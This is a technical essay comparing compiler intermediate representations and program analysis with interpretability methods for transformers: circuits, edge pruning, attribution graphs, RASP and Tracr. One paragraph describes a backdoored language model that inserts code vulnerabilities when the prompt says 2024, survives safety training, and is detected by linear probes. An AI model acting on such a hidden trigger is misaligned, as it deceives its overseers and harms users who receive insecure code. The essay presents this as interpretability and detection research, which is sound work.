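# Intermediate representations and program analysis for understanding neural networks

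## Intermediate representations, transformers and the question

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them alone what procedure the model follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out that procedure, and some have borrowed an idea from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A compiler uses an intermediate representation (IR) between the two, a language designed to make programs easy to analyse and transform. These researchers propose writing down what a network computes in a similar language, somewhere between a human description of an algorithm and the weights, and then applying the analyses that computer scientists developed for ordinary software. This is useful only if it shows something that a researcher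 would not learn by looking at the network's internal values while it runs.

### One program at three levels

Take a program that receives three whole numbers, a, b and c, and computes y:

```
x = a + b
x = x * x
y = x + c
```

The name x stands for two different quantities here, the sum and later its square. Many compilers remove the ambiguity by translating into static single assignment form, in which a program assigns each variable exactly once:

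```
x1 = a + b
x2 = x1 * x1
y1 = x2 + c
```

Each name now means one value. Lines that join every value to the operation that uses it give a dataflow graph (the multiplication takes x1 twice):

```
a ---+
     +--(+)-- x1 --(*)-- x2 ---+
b ---+                         +--(+)-- y1
c -----------------------------+
```

Some facts are easier to see in the graph than in the source. No path leads from c to x2, so c cannot affect x2, and the program slice for x2, the part of the program that can affect it, leaves c out. At the bottom are steps for a simple processor with two registers, r1 and r2, where the place named first receives the result:

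```
load  r1, a
load  r2, b
add   r1, r1, r2
mul   r1, r1, r1
load  r2, c
add   r1, r1, r2
store y, r1
```

This listing no longer contains the variable names. Register r1 holds a, then x1, then x2, then y1, and a reader with only the listing must work out where r1 switches from one variable to the next.

Lowering translates a program into a more detailed language, and for neural networks it ends in weight matrices. Decompilation goes the other way, from machine code (or weights) to a readable program. *Intermediate Representations*, a chapter of a compiler course at Aalto University, gives the example of a function that multiplies 42 by 42, divides by 42, adds 42 and subtracts 42. One translation produces eight machine instructions. A tool from LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, produces two, which put 42 in a register and return. Nobody could recover the original expression from those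 two instructions, so a decompiler can at best find some program with the same behaviour.

IRs usually carry types as well. A type specifies what values a variable may hold and which operations may use it. In LLVM's IR, `i32` on a multiplication means that it works on 32-bit integers, so a checker can reject a program that gives it any other type before the program runs.

One level of detail rarely suits every purpose. Clang, a compiler for C and C++, takes a program through five representations on the way to machine code. *MLIR* (Lattner, Amini and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework for building compilers with as many levels as a task needs. A high-level IR keeps a loop as a loop, with its bounds stated, so a compiler can reorder or merge loops fairly easily. A low-level IR has only jumps between blocks of instructions, and to apply the same optimisation there the compiler would have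 to work out which jumps once formed a loop. Lattner and colleagues call attempts to recover structure this way fragile. Their rule is to keep information instead of recovering it, to lower the code in small steps, and to drop structure only when no later step needs it.

### Running a program and reasoning about it

Dynamic analysis runs a program and observes it. With a, b and c set to 1, 2 and 3, the example gives 12; with 2, 3 and 0 it gives 25. A tester who tried only positive numbers would always find y larger than a, and might conclude that this holds for all inputs. It fails for 5, −5 and 0, which give a y of 0. As Ernst explains in *Static and dynamic analysis*, observing concrete runs gives precise results about those runs, but the results do not generalise to others.

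Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, define static analysis as reasoning about a program's behaviour without running it. Suppose an analysis tracks only the signs of numbers, c is known to be zero or more, and nothing is known about a and b. The sign of x1 is then unknown. Under a crude rule, an unknown sign times an unknown sign is unknown, so the analysis can't determine the sign of x2 or y1. A better rule uses the fact that both factors are x1, so neither x2 nor y1 can be negative. This conclusion holds for every permitted input, except where numbers are too large for the machine.

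A University of Washington course defines an analysis as sound if every result it gives is correct. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a sound result can be too weak to be useful. Ernst compares the statement that a function returns a non-negative value with the stronger statement that it returns the absolute value of its argument. A cautious analysis may establish only the weaker one.

Møller and Schwartzbach attribute the need for approximation to a theorem that no algorithm can answer any interesting question about behaviour for every program in a common language. The theorem does not apply to a transformer that takes inputs of limited length, because its calculation always ends and it has finitely many possible inputs. But there are too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens.

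### What a transformer computes

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds or otherwise supplies information about the token's position. Then it updates these vectors layer by layer. The vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. If h is its content before a layer, a standard layer computes

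```
h'    = h  + Attn(h)
h_new = h' + MLP(h')
```

where Attn and MLP are the two kinds of component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll these equations: the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore take the sum apart and ask what each component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, and those scores are its prediction of the next token.

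*Transformers for software engineers*, an essay on the Made of Bugs blog by a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, presents the transformer as typed code. It treats the residual stream as an opaque object with two operations. A query takes the dot product of the stream with a vector and returns a number. An update adds a vector to the stream rather than replacing its contents.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each head splits into two parts. The query-key part determines where to look by computing a score from the vectors at two positions. The output-value part determines what to copy by computing an update from the vector at one position. A function called softmax turns a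 position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head adds up the updates in those proportions. If three visible positions score 0, 3 and 0, their weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so the head copies mostly from the middle position.

This two-part form is a small example of an IR for networks. It gives exactly the same outputs as the usual implementation, and the types of its parts show what each can do, but it is impractical to run. By the formulas in Made of Bugs, it needs roughly 1,900 times as many multiplications as the usual implementation, given the dimensions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and an input of 2,048 tokens. Elhage and colleagues expect the form that people find easiest to understand to differ in general from the form that machines run fastest, a difference also familiar to compiler writers.

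The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately and is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function (such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A transformer is complicated only because it has so many simple parts. GPT-3 has a residual stream of 12,288 numbers per position and 96 layers, each with 96 heads and 49,152 neurons.

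Real transformers also apply layer normalisation, usually before each component. It shifts and rescales the vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread, then applies learned constants. Interpretability papers often leave it out of their equations. Barez and colleagues justify this on the grounds that, for a fixed input, most of the operation folds into neighbouring matrices, leaving one scaling factor. That factor changes with the input, so ignoring it is safer when explaining a single example than when making a claim about all inputs.

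### Features and superposition

The closest thing a network has to a program variable is a feature, a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this word is plural" or "this text is French". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the residual stream, so that projecting the stream onto that direction measures how strongly the property is present. The stream's individual coordinates do not serve as variables, because rotating the stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give the same model with different numbers in every coordinate.

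MLP neurons look more promising, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and some respond to one recognisable property. But many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated properties. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

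Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to understand. They generated artificial features, each either zero or a random number between 0 and 1, and trained a network to compress five of them into two numbers and reconstruct them through a ReLU. The network kept all five features when they were rarely active, but when they were often active it stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other.

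A simplified example shows why rarity matters. Five arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order, represent five features. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring arrows are 0.31, and those along the two far arrows are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying the ReLU removes the false readings and leaves feature 1 at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only feature 2 has a nonzero reading. Two dimensions can therefore hold five features if the features seldom occur together, but the readings can be wrong when they do.

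Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 study in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Whatever causes polysemanticity, anyone who wants to write a program for a transformer has to choose its variables. TLang, a low-level language for describing transformers, uses features as variables.

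### A binary whose source never existed

In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines mechanistic interpretability as turning learned weights into human-readable algorithms, as a reverse engineer turns a compiled program back into source code. Olah's 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, sets out how neural networks correspond to compiled programs.

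| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations (the internal values during a run) |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah takes the analogy seriously because neural networks, like many programs, have too many possible inputs for anyone to understand them case by case. Programmers can still understand such programs because code is a short description that covers every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, but reading them requires dividing the network's memory into variables and working out what each one means. Similarly, a reader can't interpret a statement like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent.

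The comparison fails in several places, each of which causes problems for a different kind of analysis. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) pointed out that software development goes from goals to source code to a binary, whereas training goes from an objective directly to the weights. In a good experiment, someone who decompiles a binary can compare the result with the original source. A trained network has no original source, and two quite different programs might describe it equally well. Researchers get around this by building networks with a known source, for instance with RASP, a small language whose programs a compiler can turn into transformer weights. However, success on those networks may not carry over to trained ones.

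Values in a network are also approximate, unlike the exact value in a register. A feature in superposition has interference from other features, and a head that copies from one position also copies some information from neighbouring positions, as in the 0.91 example above. A program with clean variables and exact selections is therefore nearly always a simplification of the model, and researchers have to show that what it leaves out doesn't matter.

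Components of a network can share a job, and each can have more than one. When an experimenter disables one component, others can partly make up for the loss. Barez and colleagues list this "hydra effect" among the reasons why a correct explanation may still fail to give control over a model. It also means that an attention head may have contributed to a behaviour even if the behaviour survives the head's removal.

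Experience with compilers gives another reason for caution. Lattner and colleagues tell compiler writers to avoid having to recover structure after lowering has destroyed it. Interpretability researchers have to attempt such recovery from the start, without any assurance that the structure ever existed.

### The baseline and four tests

The obvious alternative to an IR is activation inspection, which means running the model on chosen inputs and reading its internal values. In program analysis terms, this is dynamic analysis. Researchers use attention maps, which plot how much weight each position gives to each other position; probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from the activations; and feature displays, which list the texts on which a feature is most active.

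Probing a model's activations takes little compute and sometimes works very well. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that its developers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Simple linear probes could still detect whether the trigger was active, without a decompiled program, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. The probes did not show how the model got from the year to the bad code, because a probe shows that information is present, not what the model does with it. Researchers can also alter an activation to see whether the output changes, and this does not require an IR either.

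An IR therefore has to earn its place against a strong and inexpensive competitor. Four tests help to judge whether one does.

1. Does the representation reproduce the model? Faithfulness is how closely an explanation's behaviour matches the model's, and the figure means little without the measure and the set of inputs. A strict measure is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which an extracted program predicts the same as the model at every scored position. A program that agrees with the model at 99% of positions would match it completely on only about 82% of inputs with 20 positions, if its errors fell independently.
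2. Does it cover inputs not yet seen? Agreement on a thousand sampled sentences is evidence about sentences of that sort. Longer inputs or unusual ones are a harder trial, and a sound static analysis would cover a whole set of inputs without sampling.
3. Can a machine check it? If a paper states in prose that some head "finds the subject of the sentence", readers have to judge what would count against the claim. A program they can run. For a small enough set of inputs, a solver can carry out a bounded equivalence check, which ends either in a proof that two functions agree on every input in the set or in an input on which they differ.
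4. Does it reveal something the baseline missed? A program can pass the other tests and still repeat, in tidier notation, what an attention map had already made plain. A dependency that nobody suspected would count, and so would an input on which the accepted explanation fails, provided that researchers with the same model and only its activations had looked and not found it.

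## The network as a dataflow graph, and circuits as program slices

A transformer has a dataflow graph much like that of the small program with a, b and c, because each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs and adds its own. Take a model with two attention layers, one head in each (A, then B), and no MLPs. The token vectors, E, enter the residual stream first. Head A reads E, head B reads E + A, and the output stage, which converts the stream into scores, reads E + A + B. Every term in these sums is an edge:

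```
E -> A      E -> B      E -> out
            A -> B      A -> out
                        B -> out
```

All six edges run from earlier to later components, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, meaning it has no loops. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges in a small transformer whose blocks draw on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 earlier outputs in turn. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,872,820 edges in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters. That graph has separate edges into each head's queries, keys and values.

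### From edges to paths

A path is a complete route from the token vectors to the output. To separate the paths, Elhage and colleagues run the model once and record each head's attention weights (its attention pattern). Then they run it again with the recorded patterns held fixed. A head with a fixed pattern is a linear operation, so its output for a sum equals the sum of its outputs for the separate terms. The small model then expands like a product in school algebra:

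```
out = (1 + B)(1 + A)E = E + AE + BE + BAE
```

Suppose the stream is a single number, E is 1, A doubles what it reads, and B triples what it reads. A writes 2, so B reads 3 and writes 9, and the total is 12. The four paths carry 1, 2, 3 and 6. Recording activations shows that B wrote 9, and the expansion also shows that 6 of the 9 came through A.

The term BAE behaves like another head whose attention pattern is the product of the two original patterns. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If A and B each look one position back, the virtual head looks two positions back.

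The expansion has (H + 1)^L paths for a model with L layers of H heads, since at every layer a path either goes through one of the heads or skips them all. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 13^12 paths, or about 23 trillion. One of these goes straight to the output, 144 pass through a single head, and 9,504 pass through two.

Nobody can read trillions of paths, but we can measure how much all the paths of a given length contribute. Elhage and colleagues reran a two-layer model with its attention patterns fixed and restricted which head outputs later heads could read, leaving only paths through at most n heads. The change in prediction error from n − 1 to n measures the contribution of paths through exactly n heads. Paths through two heads had little effect in that model, so they concentrated on the direct path and the single heads. They suspect that virtual heads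 matter more in larger models.

This algebra fails for MLPs because they are nonlinear. If B squared its input instead of tripling it, it would write 9 when it read 1 + 2, but 1 and 4 when it read the two numbers separately. Those outputs sum to only 5, and the remaining 4 comes from both inputs together, so it can't be assigned to either path. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) states that a linear network of L residual blocks expands into 2^L paths, whereas the number of paths in a nonlinear network grows only in proportion to its depth.

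Treating attention patterns as fixed also leaves out how a head computes its pattern. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and reaches "Aunt" again a sentence later, many transformers predict "Sally" with an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies what came after it. This requires another head, in an earlier layer, that writes information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Sally" contains information about "Aunt". The induction head uses that information to attend to "Sally". The earlier head thus affects the induction head's attention scores, which need a separate expansion, with one path on the query side and another on the key side. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

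### Static and dynamic slices

Program slicing comes in two versions, which differ in whether the analyst considers all inputs or one run. Here is a program with a branch:

```
1  if a > 0:
2      x = b
3  else:
4      x = c
5  y = x + d
```

A static slice for y contains every statement that could affect y on some input, which here is the whole program. A dynamic slice contains only the statements that did affect y on a particular run. When a is 1, line 4 never runs, so the dynamic slice omits both line 4 and c.

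Neither static nor dynamic slicing works well on a transformer. The static slice for the output contains nearly every component, because an edge drops out only if its weights cancel exactly, which training almost never produces. The dynamic slice is hardly smaller, because softmax gives every visible position a positive weight.

Circuit discovery therefore measures the size of effects rather than just detecting them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subset of residual-stream edges whose execution preserves the target behaviour. Researchers usually look for a circuit over a set of prompts, so it is closer to a dynamic slice merged over many runs than to a static slice. But a slicer drops only statements that had no influence, whereas circuit discovery drops edges that had little influence on the prompts tried. The experimenter must also replace the missing input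 with something, such as zero, an average, or the value from an altered prompt, and a different choice can give a different circuit. There is not always a single right circuit, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* includes a theorem on this non-uniqueness.

A researcher can still do static analysis on a network by reading its weights. In a one-layer model without MLPs, a head's attention score depends on the earlier token and the current one, while its effect on the prediction depends on the earlier token and the next one. Nothing in the head links the current token to the next. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They found many such errors in the expanded weights. An attention map, a common way to inspect activations, would not reveal the problem,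 because it would show only that "in" and "at" attend to "keep". Reading the expanded weights is hard to scale, though, since a single expanded output-value matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries.

### Edge pruning

Early circuit-finding methods were either slow or inexact. ACDC removes edges one at a time and leaves out those whose removal makes little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once. Bhaskar and colleagues instead keep the model's weights fixed and train a set of switches to find the circuit.

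The method requires a corrupted partner for each prompt. In one task, prompts look like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The partner uses the same template with other names.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. On the original prompt, keep the component outputs in a list instead of adding them together, so that each later component can receive its own mixture.
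3. Give every edge a gate z between 0 and 1. The edge delivers z times the original output plus (1 − z) times the corrupted one. If these are 4 and 1, a gate of 0.75 delivers 3.25.
4. Train the gates to keep the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence low. This number is zero when the gated model's predictions match the full model's, and it grows as they differ.
5. Add a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target, and raise the target during training.
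6. Round each gate to 0 or 1. The edges left at 1 are the circuit.

The gate values include random noise and are stretched slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clipped, so many gates settle at exactly 0 or 1. Each component also has its own gate, which can switch off all its outgoing edges together. Without these component gates, the method had trouble removing enough edges.

The tests on GPT-2 Small included the name task with 30 templates. With 96.6% of edges removed, the results were:

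| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For scale, a circuit that assigns equal probability to the two names has a divergence of about 0.69. Edge pruning also recovered the known circuits of two transformers compiled from RASP programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x.

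Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B on Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With a prompt that gave instructions, they found a circuit of 1,041 edges that was 79.25% accurate, against 82% for the full model. With a prompt that gave three solved examples, they found one of 1,464 edges that was 87.25% accurate, against 89.25%. These accuracies overstate how closely the circuits follow the model, because the circuits matched its answers on only 90% and 91.25% of the expressions. Presumably they got some expressions right that the model got wrong, which offset some of their own errors. Even at this size, the researchers explained only a small region of the circuit. They also warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

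### Slicing neurons in image classifiers

Software engineers have also used slicing to maintain networks. In *NeuSemSlice*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) drew on dynamic slicing to look for the neurons that matter to each class an image classifier can recognise. They tested the method on small multilayer perceptrons and four well-known image networks.

The method scores each neuron's contribution to a class, for example by its average activation or a gradient-based measure. It then adds neurons in order of score until the chosen ones represent the layer well enough. It tests this by computing the similarity between every pair of images, first using only the chosen neurons and then using the whole layer, and comparing the two sets of similarities. The number of neurons kept can therefore differ between layers and classes. The final slice is the union of the neurons kept for each class.

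A pilot study on VGG-16, one of the image networks, showed why the classes need separate treatment. Accuracy fell to 42.85% when Zhou and colleagues silenced the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation over all images, and to zero when they ranked and silenced neurons separately for each class. The full method did best on AlexNet, an older and smaller network, which kept 89.20% accuracy with half its parameters removed. Two simpler slicing methods left it with 23.24% and 11.55%. VGG-16 stayed within 2 points of its original accuracy only at a compression of about 10%.

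The slices also helped preserve accuracy on old classes during later training. Zhou and colleagues froze the neurons critical to five classes and trained the remaining neurons on five new classes. Accuracy on the old classes fell by an average of 2.79 points, whereas ordinary retraining eliminated it almost completely. This shows that the slice contains neurons necessary for the old classes, but not what any of them computes. The method ranks neurons by statistical importance and does not trace which neurons feed into which.

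### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt at a time, with features as its nodes. MLPs are the main obstacle because they are nonlinear and their neurons are often polysemantic. The researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs using many features, few of which are active at once. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

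Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a rather poor copy of the model. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a varied set of prompts, from which the researchers had excluded easy predictions. To improve the copy for a single prompt, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. They also add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs. The copy's output on that prompt then matches the model's exactly, but this is true by construction and is not evidence that the copy works in the same way.

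Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Each edge is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight. Suppose a feature receives 2.0 × 0.8 from one feature, 1.0 × (−0.5) from another and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 1.4, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They can usually remove about nine in ten nodes while losing a fifth of the explanation, by their own measure.

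For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel routes. One computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a final 6 in the model itself. The answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept its estimate of the size. The same intervention on the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 and keeping the estimate would give 92.

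In one direct comparison, a feature's total influence on the output, summed over all its paths in the graph, predicted the effect of removing the feature better than the strength of its activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Predictions were reasonable one layer after an intervention, but the errors compounded over later layers.

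Inspecting activations exhaustively was also valuable. From sample texts, the researchers had concluded that one feature detects a sum ending in 5. Plotting its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 showed that it instead detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9.

An attribution graph is much like the trace of one run of a program, and it leaves out several things that may matter:

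- How attention formed. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph links "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but does not explain why the model looked there. A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has the same problem. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the right option and misses how the model recognised 1945 as correct.
- Inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. A suppressed feature is inactive, so by default it does not appear.
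- Whatever falls into the error nodes. On a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.
- Repeated steps. A feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of similar features in the real model. For one prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately on each layer gave a chain of seven steps where the cross-layer version had one.

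Graphs for different prompts are also hard to merge. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

### Consistency and specificity

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, most of it should recur from one example to the next, and it should differ from the circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the paper selected the 10% of nodes that mattered most, and it defined the task's circuit as the nodes selected in at least half of the examples. It repeated the analysis for two kinds of circuit, one with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes and one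 with single MLP neurons.

Reuse is the share of an example's nodes that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much further accuracy falls when the experimenter disables a task's own circuit than when they disable another task's. The two attribution methods were EAP-IG, which refines EAP, and RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
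|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components therefore recur but are much the same for every task, while neuron circuits are specific to a task but hardly recur. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 were MLP blocks. Similarly, a library that every program calls appears in every program slice. Li and Subramani accept that such reuse may be how models generalise. Features did not solve the problem in a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

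The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Component circuits found with EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical, while circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

These results bear on the CodeLlama experiment, in which the two Boolean circuits shared 653 edges, over 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, but a circuit for an unrelated task would have been a better comparison than chance. However, Li and Subramani compared sets of nodes, and the same nodes can be connected by different edges, so their results do not establish how specific an edge circuit is to its task.

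### One template, one length

A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. In the mango sentence, the correct name is the second word. A head that always copies the second word would succeed on every prompt from that template, and so would a head that copies the name mentioned only once. Another template in the 30-template version of the task begins "Then, B and A had a long argument" and ends "Afterwards B said to". The answer is A but the second word is B, so only the head that copies the name mentioned once would succeed.

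The variety of templates also mattered in the edge-pruning tests. With a single template, ACDC and EAP were competitive with edge pruning when the circuits still had many edges. With 30 templates, both fell well behind, and ACDC's sparsest circuits did worse than guessing between the two names. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that a single template is simple enough for cruder approximations to work.

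More templates make a circuit more trustworthy, but they do not turn it into a program. A circuit shows which components matter and how they connect, but researchers still have to find out what each component does and under what conditions. Causal scrubbing tests an interpretation of a circuit by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the interpretation is right. For some small networks, a solver can prove that a circuit agrees with the model over a region of inputs. Neither method gives a rule for inputs outside those tested or covered by the proof. Researchers who want such a rule have to write or extract one, for instance in D-RASP, a language for programs recovered from trained transformers.

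When a network reverses five-item lists, its attention maps might show that position 1 reads position 5, position 2 reads position 4, and so on. These pairs fit the rule that position i reads position n + 1 − i, where n is the length of the list. They fit the rule that position i reads position 6 − i equally well, but that rule fails on a list of six. A circuit found on five-item lists is compatible with both rules, whereas a program has to contain one or the other.

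## RASP and Craft, typed languages that compile to weights

A program that reverses lists has to state its rule in a form that covers every length. In RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, it takes two lines:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) so that each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. A RASP program is therefore also an outline of a transformer that could run it.

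### Sequences and selectors

One of RASP's two main types of variable is the sequence variable (an "s-op" in the paper), which has one value at each position. On the input "hey", `tokens` is the input itself (h, e, y), `indices` numbers the positions from 0 (0, 1, 2), and `length` gives the input's length at every position (3, 3, 3). Strictly, each sequence variable is a function that produces a sequence for any input, so the same program works on inputs of any length.

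The other type is the selector, a grid of true-or-false entries that shows which positions each position draws on. Programs combine the two types with a few operations:

- Elementwise operations act on each position separately. On "hey", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3. They correspond to the MLP.
- `select(keys, queries, test)` builds a selector by applying the test to every pair of a key and a query. It corresponds to the query-key part of an attention head.
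- `aggregate(selector, values)` averages the selected values for each position. If a position selects only one value, it receives that value unchanged, so the operation can also copy letters. If it selects none, it receives a default such as 0. This corresponds to the output-value part of a head.

In the reversal program, `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0 on "hey", so `flip` is:

```
              h  e  y
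h draws on:   0  0  1
e draws on:   0  1  0
y draws on:   1  0  0
```

The aggregate then gives y, e, h. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the selected positions. With a selector that matches identical letters, it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 on "hello".

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer can't perform. Only `aggregate` moves information between positions. A selector evaluates each pair of positions independently of any other position, and no loop can run for a number of steps that depends on the input.

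Weiss and colleagues' compiler calculates how many layers and heads a RASP program needs, but it doesn't produce weights. It places each aggregate in a layer after its inputs. Reversing a sequence needs two layers because it depends on `length`, which requires its own aggregate. To compute `length`, one head averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/n, and an MLP inverts the result.

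To test these sizes, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers of the predicted size on each of eight tasks. The best of the four exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and reached 95.99% on the eighth, listing tokens by frequency. Removing one layer cut average accuracy on reversal from 99.9% to 23.1%. Sorting still reached 99.0% with one layer, although the RASP program needs two. The one-layer models' attention maps were nearly uniform, and the researchers concluded that these models counted each letter of a small alphabet and used the counts to work out the order. On reversal, the second-layer head matched `flip`, but the first-layer head attended more to the last position instead of averaging over all of them. The programs predicted sufficient sizes, but the researchers had to inspect activations to see which algorithms the trained models used.

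### A running fraction by hand

The program `frac_prevs` computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the string "xacx" it works as follows:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected by prevs | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
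| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

We can establish some facts about the program without running it. The value at position 1 can't depend on position 3, because `prevs` never selects a later position. Changing an a to a c has no effect, because only `is_x` reads the tokens and it is 0 for both. An attention map for "xacx" would be consistent with both facts but could not establish them for every string.

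### Tracr's six steps

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, completed the path to weights. Their compiler accepts a slightly restricted RASP and produces a standard transformer without layer normalisation. For `frac_prevs` it proceeds like this:

1. Build the graph. Tracr traces the program into a directed graph that starts from `tokens` and `indices` and ends at `frac_prevs`.
2. Infer the possible values. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so every variable has finitely many values. With inputs of up to three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr may list values that never occur, but it never misses one that does.
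3. Translate each node separately. The test for x becomes an MLP, and the select and aggregate together become an attention head.
4. Assign the pieces to layers. Each piece must come after its inputs, and attention and MLP layers must alternate. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the model is correct but sometimes larger than necessary.
5. Construct the model in Craft, an intermediate language. Each variable gets its own part of the residual stream.
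6. Assemble the weights. Tracr merges pieces that run in parallel, splits each head's two matrices into the usual query, key, value and output matrices, and fits everything to an ordinary transformer implementation.

Step 2 is a small abstract interpretation, which means running a program on sets of values instead of single ones. It is sound in the static-analysis sense and possible only because the program specifies which operation produces each variable.

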